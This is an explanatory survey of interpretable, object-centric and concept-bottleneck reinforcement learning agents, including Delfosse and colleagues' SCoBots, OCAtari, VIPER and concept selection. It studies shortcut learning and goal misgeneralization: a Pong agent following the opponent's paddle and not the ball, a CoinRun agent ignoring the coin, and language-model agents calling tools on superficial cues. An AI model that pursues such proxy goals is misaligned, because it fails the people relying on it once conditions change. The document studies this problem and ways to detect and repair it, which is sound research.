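# Object-centric and concept-bottleneck reinforcement learning agents: finding and repairing shortcut goals

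## Background: shortcuts, proxy goals and agents that can be read

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a program to play the Atari game Pong and found that it positioned its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle was and largely ignored the ball. They could see this because the program chose its moves using human-readable rules about named objects on the screen.

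Most game-playing programs are neural networks with many numerical parameters, and you can't tell from a high score how the network earns it. Object-centric agents take a list of objects as input instead of an image. Concept-bottleneck agents also pass all information through a layer of named, human-understandable quantities, such as the distance between ball and paddle, before choosing an action. Much of the work on combining the two approaches comes from one group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which includes Delfosse and colleagues.

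### Reinforcement learning, by way of Pong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, occasionally receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In Pong, the agent moves the right-hand paddle and a built-in computer opponent moves the left. The information available to the agent at a given moment is called the state. In the standard version, documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, the state is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The agent picks one of six actions (do nothing, press fire, move in either direction, or move in either direction while firing). It gains a point when the ball passes the opponent and loses one when the ball passes its own paddle.

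A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that an agent uses to pick an action in each state. A single image does not show which way the ball is flying, so designers commonly feed the network several frames at once. For comparison, Delfosse and colleagues used pixel agents, whose networks take the raw screen image as input. These agents received four successive black-and-white frames.

Training aims at a high return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for a little less:

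G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies just below 1. Delfosse and colleagues set it to 0.99 and put the time from the start of a rally to the reward at about 60 steps, so a point the agent will win is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or roughly 0.55, when the rally begins. The formula has no term for the ball, so if one policy tracks the ball and another earns the same return by tracking something that moves with it, the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

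Most agents in this literature learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent alternates between playing with its current policy and making several small updates that raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Large updates can ruin a working policy, so a clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its old value in one round. In the setting that worked best in the paper's tests, the incentive disappears beyond a 20 percent change in either direction.

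Pong is one of hundreds of Atari 2600 games in the benchmark that *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced. The games were designed to challenge people. The console is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, an agent can therefore reach top scores by memorizing a sequence of presses and ignoring the screen. Current versions of the benchmark guard against this with "sticky" actions, where the game has a 25 percent chance of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one. Sticky actions do not address subtler ways of scoring well for a bad reason.

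Raw scores mean different things in different games, so researchers usually report a human-normalized score:

normalized score = 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

Normalized scores put random play at 0 and a human reference player at 100 (or at 1, where the factor of 100 is dropped). For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues use −20.7 points for random play and 14.6 for the human, so a draw scores about 59 and a 21–0 win about 118. The scale depends heavily on the reference player. In Boxing, the human scores 4.3 and random play 0.1, so each extra point adds almost 24 to the normalized score. Delfosse and colleagues used a human score of 100 in one chart to keep the Boxing bars readable. Averages over several games are therefore somewhat suspect.

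### Shortcuts

The wider problem is called shortcut learning, a term from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons were in other places, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

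At least three rules classify the training pictures perfectly: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels (the moons are smaller). Distinguishing these rules requires a test in which the cues disagree, because a test set made in the same way as the training set, however large, gives them all the same score. Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by where they work. Some fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts also work on those new examples and fail only when conditions change, while the intended rule works in all three cases.

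This also happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in x-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning learned to call a tool in response to a superficial cue in the prompt, whether or not the task needed the tool. The effect largely disappeared once the correlation between cue and task dropped below about 80 percent, which suggests that a cue must be a good predictor to become a shortcut but need not be perfect.

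For an agent that plays a game, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but not after conditions change.

### Proxy goals and the CoinRun experiment

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may stop doing anything sensible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished this breakdown from a more troubling failure, goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This wrong goal is a proxy goal, meaning one that coincided with the intended goal during training.

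Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, by reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a pixel agent with PPO on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin on the way.

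Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A baseline that only moves or jumps to the right got it in 55.50 percent, so most of the coins simply lay in the way. They score differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. To correct the agent's goal, their algorithm proposed two candidates, and a person chose between them by looking at a picture of each. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. Their company owns the algorithm, which makes the result hard for others to check.

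"Go right" and "go to the wall" described the agent's learned goal equally well on the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues built special levels with a wall that the character could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached such a wall, it continued through, so "go right" was the better description. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. It took an experiment designed for the purpose to show that the policy and the critic had learned different proxies, neither of them the coin.

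The formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour. The first treats the agent as pursuing a reward function and averages over possible reward functions. The second treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new conditions and, on average, its behaviour is more probable under the goal-pursuing explanation. On a small grid, the goal-pursuing explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a simulated policy that kept walking to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got lost off it. Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition also does not specify what counts as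 low reward.

Training may settle on a proxy because the proxy rests on simpler features than the real goal, because it is rewarded more often or, above all, because pursuing it may lose no reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that if situations in which the proxy and the goal call for different behavior are rare enough in training, a policy that pursues the proxy is close to optimal by the usual standard of expected return. One remedy is to make such situations more common. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make an agent cope with coins anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze where the agent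 looked for cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to scatter the cheese over quite a large region before the agent gave up on the corner.

All of this requires someone to suspect the proxy first. A researcher has to think of the coin's position as a possible cue before varying it, and a game with many moving parts has many possible cues.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model bases its answer only on a short list of named concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) studies the version ŷ = f(g(x)), where g maps an input x, such as a photograph, to the concepts and f maps the concepts to the final answer, so the input can affect the answer only through the concepts.

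In a bird identification task, the function g turns a photograph into 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as "the wing is black", and f uses these to predict which of 200 species the bird belongs to. If g gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that entry and have f recompute the answer. A person can also change the wing colour to see whether the predicted species changes, which shows what the model's answer depends on but not what makes a bird a member of its species. In a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

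Koh and colleagues also tested the models against a shortcut. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own kind of background, and reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network got 63 percent of the species wrong. The bottleneck models got 48 to 50 percent wrong, presumably because many species share an attribute like black wings, so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training. This is still a poor result, since bottleneck models get only 20 to 24 percent wrong on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the gain depends on which concepts one chooses and how the conditions change.

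A second worry is that the concepts may not match their names. When Koh and colleagues trained g and f together and gave the final answer too much weight, the concept values drifted away from their labels, and replacing them with the true values made the answers slightly worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists this passing of extra information through the concept layer, known as concept leakage, among the main limitations of the approach. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points to several models that allow leakage and respond to a person's corrections as well as models with hardly any. The worry is less serious if fixed formulas compute the concepts, because training then cannot change what each concept measures.

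### A Pong frame as a list of objects

The Darmstadt agents take this route. An object-centric state replaces the image with a list of the objects in it and their properties. Here is one Pong frame in that form, with invented coordinates, where y is the number of pixels down from the top of the screen.

| Object | x | y | previous x | previous y | width | height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own paddle | 140 | 96 | 140 | 96 | 4 | 16 |
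| opponent's paddle | 16 | 118 | 16 | 116 | 4 | 16 |
| ball | 84 | 121 | 80 | 119 | 2 | 4 |

The colour image contains 100,800 numbers, and the table contains 18. An object-vector agent feeds such a table to a neural network, so people can read its input but not its reasoning. Delfosse and colleagues' Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent (SCoBot) adds relational concepts, which fixed formulas compute from one or more objects. It then uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those concepts, to choose an action.

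Two relational concepts are easy to work out from the table. The ball is 25 pixels lower than the agent's paddle, and the opponent's paddle is 22 pixels lower. Based on either number, the agent should move down. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the two numbers will lead to the same move in most frames, and an agent can win points by using either.

A bottleneck does not prevent this shortcut, because the opponent's paddle is on the list of concepts, unlike the background in the bird photographs. The more modest benefit of a readable agent is that a person can look at its rules, see that they use the opponent's paddle where they should use the ball, and change them.

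## Extracting the objects and choosing the concepts

Atari games do not provide a list of their objects, so anyone building a SCoBot must first find a way to produce one. The builder then chooses which quantities to calculate from the list and which of them the agent may use. These choices come before training and limit what a person can later find in the agent's rules.

### Reading objects from the game's memory

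Atari 2600 games store information about their objects in the console's 128 bytes of working memory. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) identifies which bytes hold the objects' positions in 44 games. The paper's software, also called OCAtari, runs a game and maintains a list of its objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. SCoBots get their objects from this software.

To decode the memory, the researchers needed a second method that finds objects in the image. Atari games use few colours, so a program can find most objects by their colour and the part of the screen they appear in. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the scores but always stays in its own strip. People, random agents and trained agents played the games while the colour method tracked the objects, and the researchers looked for bytes that changed along with each object's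 position. They also altered individual bytes to see what changed on the screen. Some values needed more decoding. In Kangaroo, the memory holds the player's height as a category instead of a number of pixels.

Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than searching for colours, which matters when an agent trains on 20 million frames. But someone has to reverse-engineer every game, and the method only works where a program can read the game's memory.

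Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues compared the memory and colour methods over 500 frames per game and player. They counted an object as correct if both methods put its centre within 5 pixels of the same spot. Precision is the share of objects on the memory list that the colour method also found, recall is the share of the colour method's objects that were on the memory list, and the F1 score combines the two. For Pong with a random player, precision was 90.0 percent, recall 99.1 percent and F1 94.3 percent. Precision is lower partly because the memory method is designed to keep listing objects while they blink or overlap. The average F1 score across all games was 91.3 percent, but it was only 64.7 percent for Gopher and 20.8 percent for the enemy missiles in Assault.

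These figures measure how well the two methods agree, not how well either matches the game. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, used OCAtari in a system where a language model writes small programs that predict how each object will move. They found that it "does not reliably extract objects" and had to patch it for every game, so they limited themselves to Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They fixed bugs that kept some objects off the list, and corrected the boxes around objects so that two boxes touch when the objects do. Montezuma's Revenge had scored at least 99 percent on precision and recall in OCAtari's comparison, but that comparison cannot detect an object that both methods leave out. Its 5-pixel tolerance is also larger than the Pong ball, so a box could miss the ball completely and still count as correct.

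If an agent only has to learn to play, a box that is always off by the same few pixels probably does little harm, since training can adjust for it. A missing object is more serious, and OCAtari leaves out walls and mazes because it defines objects as small things that the agent can interact with. In Pong, an agent can learn from experience where the top and bottom of the screen are. In Ms. Pac-Man, the memory does not contain the maze, so the agent's list of objects does not either. An agent might still learn parts of the maze, but its rules would contain them only as unexplained thresholds on its coordinates, and a reader would have to work out that x > 40 means there is a wall.

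The memory method also provides the positions of objects that are not visible on the screen. Flicker should therefore make little difference to an agent that gets the ball's position from memory. This makes Delfosse and colleagues' suggestion that their Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers doubtful for the SCoBots themselves.

### Finding objects in the image

When the memory is not accessible, a trained detector has to find the objects. Supervised detectors learn from frames in which someone has marked the objects. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues published a set of Atari frames for this purpose, along with the object lists from both of their methods. Unsupervised detectors need only the frames. One of them, SPACE, compresses an image into separate codes for the background and for each object's location and appearance, and learns by trying to reconstruct the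 image from these codes.

Unsupervised detectors perform poorly on Atari because many objects are only a few pixels in size. In the OCAtari tests, SPACE averaged an F1 score of 31.5 percent over seven games and scored 10.7 percent in Pong. The Darmstadt group's improved version, which also learns from the objects' motion, averaged 77.3 percent and scored 87.4 percent in Pong. Reading the game's memory gave 93.9 percent on average.

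Delfosse and colleagues tested how much accuracy an agent needs by adding errors to the objects from memory. They dropped each object with a 5 percent probability and shifted its position on each axis by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. They trained agents on these noisy lists in nine games, and only the Kangaroo agents did noticeably worse. This is quite a lot of noise, because if the errors in successive frames are independent, the velocity, which is the difference between two positions, has an error with a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 pixels per step.

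There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The agents in the noise test chose their actions with neural networks, which may be less affected by noise than the decision tree that a person would read. Random errors also tend to cancel out over time, while a real detector may make the same mistake on every picture of the same kind.

In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) built agents with a real detector. They trained the improved version of SPACE on 2,048 short sequences of frames from a random player. For each object in a frame, the detector outputs a box and a numerical code for the object's appearance. A clustering algorithm sorts the codes into as many groups as there are types of object, and a small set of labelled objects provides the group names. A tracking program then links each object to the nearest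 one in the previous frame, because calculating a velocity requires two positions of the same object.

The detector often missed the ball in Pong. In Skiing it got only about four out of five objects right and labelled many trees as the player. Boxing had the best detection scores of the three games.

Grandien and colleagues then trained neural networks to play Pong and Boxing, using either the full list of relational concepts or a shorter list that people had chosen for the SCoBots, and converted the networks into if–then rules. The table shows average scores over five games for networks with two hidden layers. The maximum score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

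| Policy and source of objects | Pong, full list | Pong, short list | Boxing, full list | Boxing, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| network, objects from memory | 17.4 | 19.0 | 93.0 | 78.8 |
| network, detected objects | 16.8 | 16.8 | 65.0 | 39.8 |
| rules, objects from memory | 4.8 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 67.2 |
| rules, detected objects | −7.6 | 14.4 | 51.8 | 37.8 |

For comparison, pixel agents scored 16.4 in Pong and 90.3 in Boxing. In Pong, using the detector barely lowers the networks' scores, and one set of rules that works from the image scores 14.4. The short list for Pong leaves out the opponent, so these rules cannot use the opponent's paddle. In Boxing, using the detector lowers the networks' scores by 28 points with the full list and 39 with the short one, even though Boxing had the best detection scores. Detection scores are therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will play,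 perhaps because landing a punch requires more precise positions than a high detection score does.

Grandien and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences in the table mean little. The results also depend on the size of the network. With one hidden layer and the full list, replacing the objects read from memory with detected ones cut the Pong score from 17.0 to 5.4. Because the detector was trained on a random player's games, it would not detect objects that only appear later in a game.

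Detection errors also make the rules harder to trust. If the detector sometimes mistakes a tree for the player, a rule based on the distance between the player and a flag will then use the distance between the tree and the flag. The rule still looks sensible, so a person can only find the problem by comparing the detected objects with the picture.

### From objects to relational concepts

Once there is a list of objects, a SCoBot calculates relations between them. Delfosse and colleagues write the agent's policy as a chain of three functions:

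s → Ω → Γ → a, where Ω = ω(s), Γ = μ(Ω) and a = ρ(Γ)

The object extractor ω turns the last few frames s into a set of objects Ω. The relation extractor μ turns the objects into a list of numbers Γ, which the action selector ρ uses to choose an action a. The relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions, F, and does not learn. Each function takes one or more objects and returns one or more numbers. A user can add functions to F or remove them. F can include the identity function, which returns an object's properties unchanged. The SCoBots use the following properties and relations.

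| Name | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| class | property | type of object, such as "ball" |
| position and previous position | property | x and y in the current and the previous frame |
| size | property | height and width |
| orientation | property | direction the object faces, if available |
| RGB | property | the object's most common colour, as three numbers |
| distance | relation | difference between two objects along x or y |
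| Euclidean distance | relation | straight-line distance between two objects |
| trajectory | relation | the point on one object's straight path that is closest to another object |
| centre | relation | midpoint between two objects |
| speed and velocity | relation | pixels moved per step, without and with direction |
| colour | relation | name of the colour, such as "red" |
| k closest | relation | restricts the list to the k objects of a class that are closest to the player |

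Even a simple game produces a lot of concepts. Suppose a Pong agent gets only the positions, previous positions, distances along each axis, and velocities of the two paddles and the ball:

- The positions are 3 × 2 = 6 numbers.
- The previous positions are another 6.
- The distances are 12 numbers. As Grandien and colleagues explain, the SCoBot code counts both the distance from the ball to the paddle and the distance from the paddle to the ball, so three objects form six ordered pairs, each with two axes.
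- The velocities are 3 × 2 = 6 numbers.

This makes 30 concepts. With n objects there are 2n² + 4n, so ten objects would give 240. In Pong, 14 of the 30 concepts involve the opponent's paddle: 6 for its position, previous position and velocity, and 8 for its distances to and from the other two objects. An agent could rely on the opponent through any of these 14, and removing them would leave 16.

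The 30 numbers contain no more information than the 12 current and previous coordinates, because the functions calculate the rest from them. Delfosse and colleagues tested whether the relations are still useful by removing them. Agents with neural networks did significantly worse in only one of nine games, Seaquest, but agents with decision trees did worse in six. A neural network can subtract one coordinate from another itself, whereas a decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold. If the tree has the vertical distance between ball and paddle, it can determine whether the ball is lower with a single comparison. If it has only the two heights, it needs a series of checks, such as whether the ball is below 50 and the paddle above 50, then whether the ball is below 60 and the paddle above 60, and the result is still only approximate.

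Calculating a long list of concepts slows training. Training averaged 12 hours and 27 minutes per game with the full list, compared with 7 hours and 35 minutes with manually shortened lists and 10 hours and 47 minutes for pixel agents. Seaquest, which has many objects, took more than 25 hours with the full list. The code calculates the concepts one after another on a single processor core, so it could be made faster.

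The code numbers objects of the same class by their distance from the player, so "Monkey 1" in a rule is whichever monkey is closest at the moment, and may be a different monkey in the next frame. If there are more objects than the list has room for, the code drops the most distant ones. When an object is missing, the code sets all relations involving it to zero. A vertical distance of zero also means the ball is exactly level with the paddle, so a rule that uses only this distance treats a missed ball and an aligned one the same way.

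The set F also determines which strategies the rules can express readably. All the functions use at most two frames, and the trajectory function assumes a straight path. If an agent learned how the ball bounces off the wall, it would have no concept for the bounce, and its rules would spread that knowledge over many thresholds.

### Choosing the concepts with an algorithm

For the guided SCoBots, people decided which concepts an agent needs in each game. In Pong, they kept the positions, previous positions, distances and velocities, and dropped the opponent. Human judgement can also remove useful concepts. The short list for Boxing leaves out previous positions and velocities, and in the table above, the networks with objects from memory scored 78.8 with the short list and 93.0 without it.

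Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, use an algorithm to select at most k concepts from a large bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the ball's horizontal velocity is below −1". The selected concepts should distinguish two situations if the difference matters for what to do.

They illustrate this with four places arranged in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can stay or move one place left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 in odd-numbered places and nothing in even ones. If its only concept is "the number is even", it can learn to stay in odd places and leave even ones, which earns a total of 9.5. If its only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", places 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so the agent has to do the same thing in all three. It leaves place 1 even though it should stay there, and earns a total of 9.1.

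The formal version uses Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference between two states s and s′ is the largest gap between their Q-values for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest D between any two states for which all the selected concepts have the same values. If ε is small, the concepts only confuse states in which every action is worth about the same. Raman and colleagues use an earlier result about grouping states to show that the best policy using these concepts loses only a limited amount compared with the best policy overall:

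V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V* is the expected return of the best policy, V_c is that of the best policy using the selected concepts, and γ is the discount factor. In practice the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 × ε. Returns in Pong lie between −21 and 21, so no policy can fall more than 42 points short of the best one, and the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.002.

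Finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS) uses a standard optimization program to find a set that minimizes the total D between confused states while distinguishing at least 75 percent of the pairs of states that call for different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the smallest possible ε in a version without the 75 percent requirement and with an extra constraint on the order in which the algorithm separates pairs of states. They dropped this constraint in their experiments because the results were better without it, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

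The researchers tested DRS in five environments: Pong, Boxing, balancing a pole on a cart, a grid world with a key and a door, and a simulation of insulin dosing for people with diabetes. In each, DRS selected a quarter of the available concepts, and the researchers compared the resulting agents with agents whose concepts were chosen at random or by one of two simpler rules. When the concept values were always correct, DRS did 159 percent better than the best alternative in the pole task, 44 percent better in the insulin task, 28 percent better in the grid world and 5 percent better in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a neural network estimated the concepts from images, with some errors, DRS or a variant that accounts for the errors did best or close to best in all four environments tested, including Pong. The researchers suggest that the concepts selected for Pong cope better with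 uncertainty, but this does not explain why they did poorly when the concept values were always correct.

In the grid world, DRS consistently selected concepts about the direction the agent faces. The agent clearly needs these concepts, but the two simpler rules missed them. Raman and colleagues also applied DRS to the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, for which researchers had chosen 112 of 312 attributes by hand. DRS chose the same 112, but so did a simple rule that prioritises attributes that vary a lot, so this result does not favour DRS.

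An algorithm like this may not prevent a shortcut. It takes its Q-values from a policy already trained in the ordinary game, and its states from that policy's games. The opponent follows the ball, so a concept about the height of the opponent's paddle separates nearly the same states as a concept about the ball's height. The criterion therefore doesn't favor the ball, and because the number of concepts is limited, there is little reason to select both. Raman and colleagues' bank for Pong contains 228 concepts, several of them about the opponent, but their breakdown of selected concepts covers the grid world, not Pong. If the algorithm dropped the ball's height, the agent would have to use the shortcut, and a person reading its rules could not tell whether it would have preferred the ball.

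DRS does not need a very good policy to start from. In the grid world, it did just as well with Q-values from a policy that had trained for only 100,000 steps. Raman and colleagues prove that if the estimated Q-values are off by at most δ, the abstraction error grows by at most 4δ. These results concern how well the agent plays, so they don't guarantee that DRS will avoid a cue that works just as well as the right one during training.

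### Learning concepts from a few labels

Outside Atari, there is often no memory to read and no formula that turns an image into a concept, so a neural network has to learn the concepts from labelled examples, as in the bird models. This is harder in reinforcement learning because an agent sees millions of images during training, and earlier methods assumed that every image was labelled.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of labels needed. As in Koh and colleagues' work, a network g estimates the concepts and a network f acts on them. The method alternates between training g on labelled images and training f by reinforcement learning while g stays fixed. It spreads the labels over several rounds because an untrained agent sees only the early parts of a game, and if all the labels were used there, g would have no labelled images from the later parts.

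In each round, the current agent plays and the method keeps a random selection of the images, since successive frames are nearly identical and labelling all of them would be a waste. To decide which of the remaining images to label, it trains several copies of the concept network and looks for images on which they disagree. For concepts with a fixed set of possible values, the disagreement is

α(s) = 1 − (share of the copies that give the most common answer)

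α is 0.4 if three of five copies put the ball in the same place and 0 if all five agree. The method requests labels for the images with the highest α. For concepts with continuous values, it uses the variance of the copies' answers instead.

LICORICE needed at most 500 labelled images in three of the five environments tested and at most 5,000 in the other two, without a loss in performance. The labels came from the games' code or memory, which stood in for a perfect human annotator, but real people get tired and make mistakes. Ye and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to label the images, for instance by asking it for an object's coordinates, and this worked in only some environments. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what current models could do.

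Because g stays fixed while f learns, the reward cannot add extra information to the concepts, which removes one cause of concept leakage. Raman and colleagues also train the two networks one after the other, but they pass on the concept network's raw outputs instead of rounding them to yes or no, which can allow more leakage.

The bigger difference from a SCoBot is that the concept values are now estimates, which are reliable only for images similar to the labelled ones. In the last round of training, Ye and colleagues therefore train a new f from scratch and penalize it for straying too far from the previous policy, so that the agent keeps seeing the kinds of images that already have labels. This safeguard doesn't apply when someone tests the agent in an altered game. For example, a tester might hide the opponent in Pong to find out whether the agent depends on it. A network that has learned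 to estimate the opponent's position will still output some number for the invisible paddle, and the unfamiliar image might also distort its estimate of the ball's position. If the agent starts to lose, the cause could be a rule that relies on the opponent or a wrong estimate of the ball's position. The tester would have to compare the estimates with the true positions to tell which.

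## Training the agent and turning it into readable rules

Once its concepts are settled, a SCoBot needs a rule for choosing an action from them. Delfosse and colleagues want this rule to be a decision tree so that people can read it. They first train a small neural network on the concepts and then copy its behaviour into a tree, so the rules people read are derived from the trained network rather than learned directly.

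### Why a network comes first

PPO improves a policy by changing every parameter slightly in the direction that makes good actions more likely. This suits a neural network, where a slight change in a parameter slightly changes the probabilities of the actions. It suits a decision tree less well, because moving a threshold from 12 pixels to 12.1 leaves the action unchanged in most frames and reverses it in a few, and the choice of which concept a node tests cannot change gradually.

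*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compared the two routes on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. An older method that trains a tree during play averaged 104.3 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. The paper's own method copied a tree from a neural network, and that tree got all 200 points with a single question. A very small tree could therefore play perfectly, but it was hard to find by trial and error.

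The SCoBot's network has two layers of 64 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With the 30 Pong concepts counted earlier and six actions, the network has about 6,500 adjustable numbers. A second network of the same shape serves as the critic. Delfosse and colleagues train both with PPO for 20 million frames, on eight copies of the game at once, and repeat the training with three random seeds.

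To justify the copying step, they cite a 2022 proof by Çağlar Aytekin that every network of this type is equivalent to some decision tree. Each unit is either on (positive) or off, and once you know which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum. A tree could therefore test each unit in turn and reproduce the network exactly. But with 128 units, a path through this tree could contain 128 tests, each on a weighted sum of all the concepts. Nobody could read that, so people read a much smaller tree that approximates the network.

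### VIPER step by step

The best-known method for making such a copy is Bastani and colleagues' VIPER. It starts from a trained network and its Q-values, which estimate the return from each action.

1. The network plays some games, and the program records every state along with the network's action.
2. The program draws a new sample from this record, in which states where a wrong action costs more appear more often.
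3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample. It repeatedly looks for the concept and threshold that best separate states with different actions.
4. The tree plays some games. The program records the states that the tree reaches, along with the action the network would have chosen in each, and adds them to the record.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keeps the tree that does best in a validation test.

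Step 4 is included because the tree copies the network imperfectly, and its mistakes lead it to states that the network never visits. For example, if the network always has its paddle in place on time, its own games contain no example of what to do when the paddle is far too low. Once the tree has played, the record includes such states.

The weight in step 2 is the difference between what the network expects if it plays on as usual and what it expects after the worst possible action:

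w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

When the ball is on the far side of the screen, the Q-values might be 0.52 for moving up, 0.52 for staying and 0.50 for moving down. The weight is the highest value minus the lowest, or 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 0.60 for moving up and −0.80 for moving down, which gives a weight of 1.40. This state is therefore 70 times as likely to enter the sample.

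Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show what goes wrong without weights. The agent starts in the middle. A prize worth T − α, where α is less than 1, is at the right-hand end. Near the left-hand end, a turning leads down to a prize worth T, so the best policy is to walk left and take the turning. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best one at every step except the turning but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the best policy. A method that only counts wrong actions would choose the policy that always walks left.

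They also prove a bound for the weighted method. If J is the negative of a policy's expected return, T the number of steps in a game and ε the average weighted error of the copy, then

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + Tε + a small term

The corresponding bound for DAGGER, the older imitation method that VIPER builds on, uses an unweighted error and multiplies Tε by the most reward that a single mistake can lose. In a game where one mistake loses all later reward, this factor can grow as large as the length of the game. The weighted bound is only better if the copy is accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most reward, because ε already includes that loss. The proof also requires a kind of error function that decision trees do not have, so it does not cover VIPER's trees.

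In practice, the weights made the trees much smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each and produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, like the network it copied. The smallest DAGGER tree that did as well had 7,967 nodes. To average a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAGGER needed 3,459. VIPER's trees are still not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They also play poorly if a tree is a bad fit for the network's policy, according to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021).

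Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did not find the advantage on Atari Pong. For a given number of nodes, trees with and without the weights scored about the same on average. Kohler and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that their trees could use more powerful tests and that their networks' Q-values may not have been good. The second reason matters for SCoBots, because they are trained with PPO, which does not produce Q-values. In place of Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight is then high wherever the network gives some action a probability near zero, so it measures the network's confidence and only indirectly how harmful a mistake would be.

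Some SCoBots are made with ECLAIRE, a method that extracts if–then rules, instead of VIPER. One version of Delfosse and colleagues' paper names ECLAIRE as the copying method, though it describes the copy as a decision tree. Grandien and colleagues also used ECLAIRE. They recorded 50,000 states while the network played, with a random action a quarter of the time, and extracted the rules from this record. When rules that apply to the same state disagree, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence. The rules are not used to play during the copying, so the record contains no states reached through their own mistakes. The random actions only partly make up for this, which may be one reason some of the Pong rules lost so many points.

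### Scores on nine games

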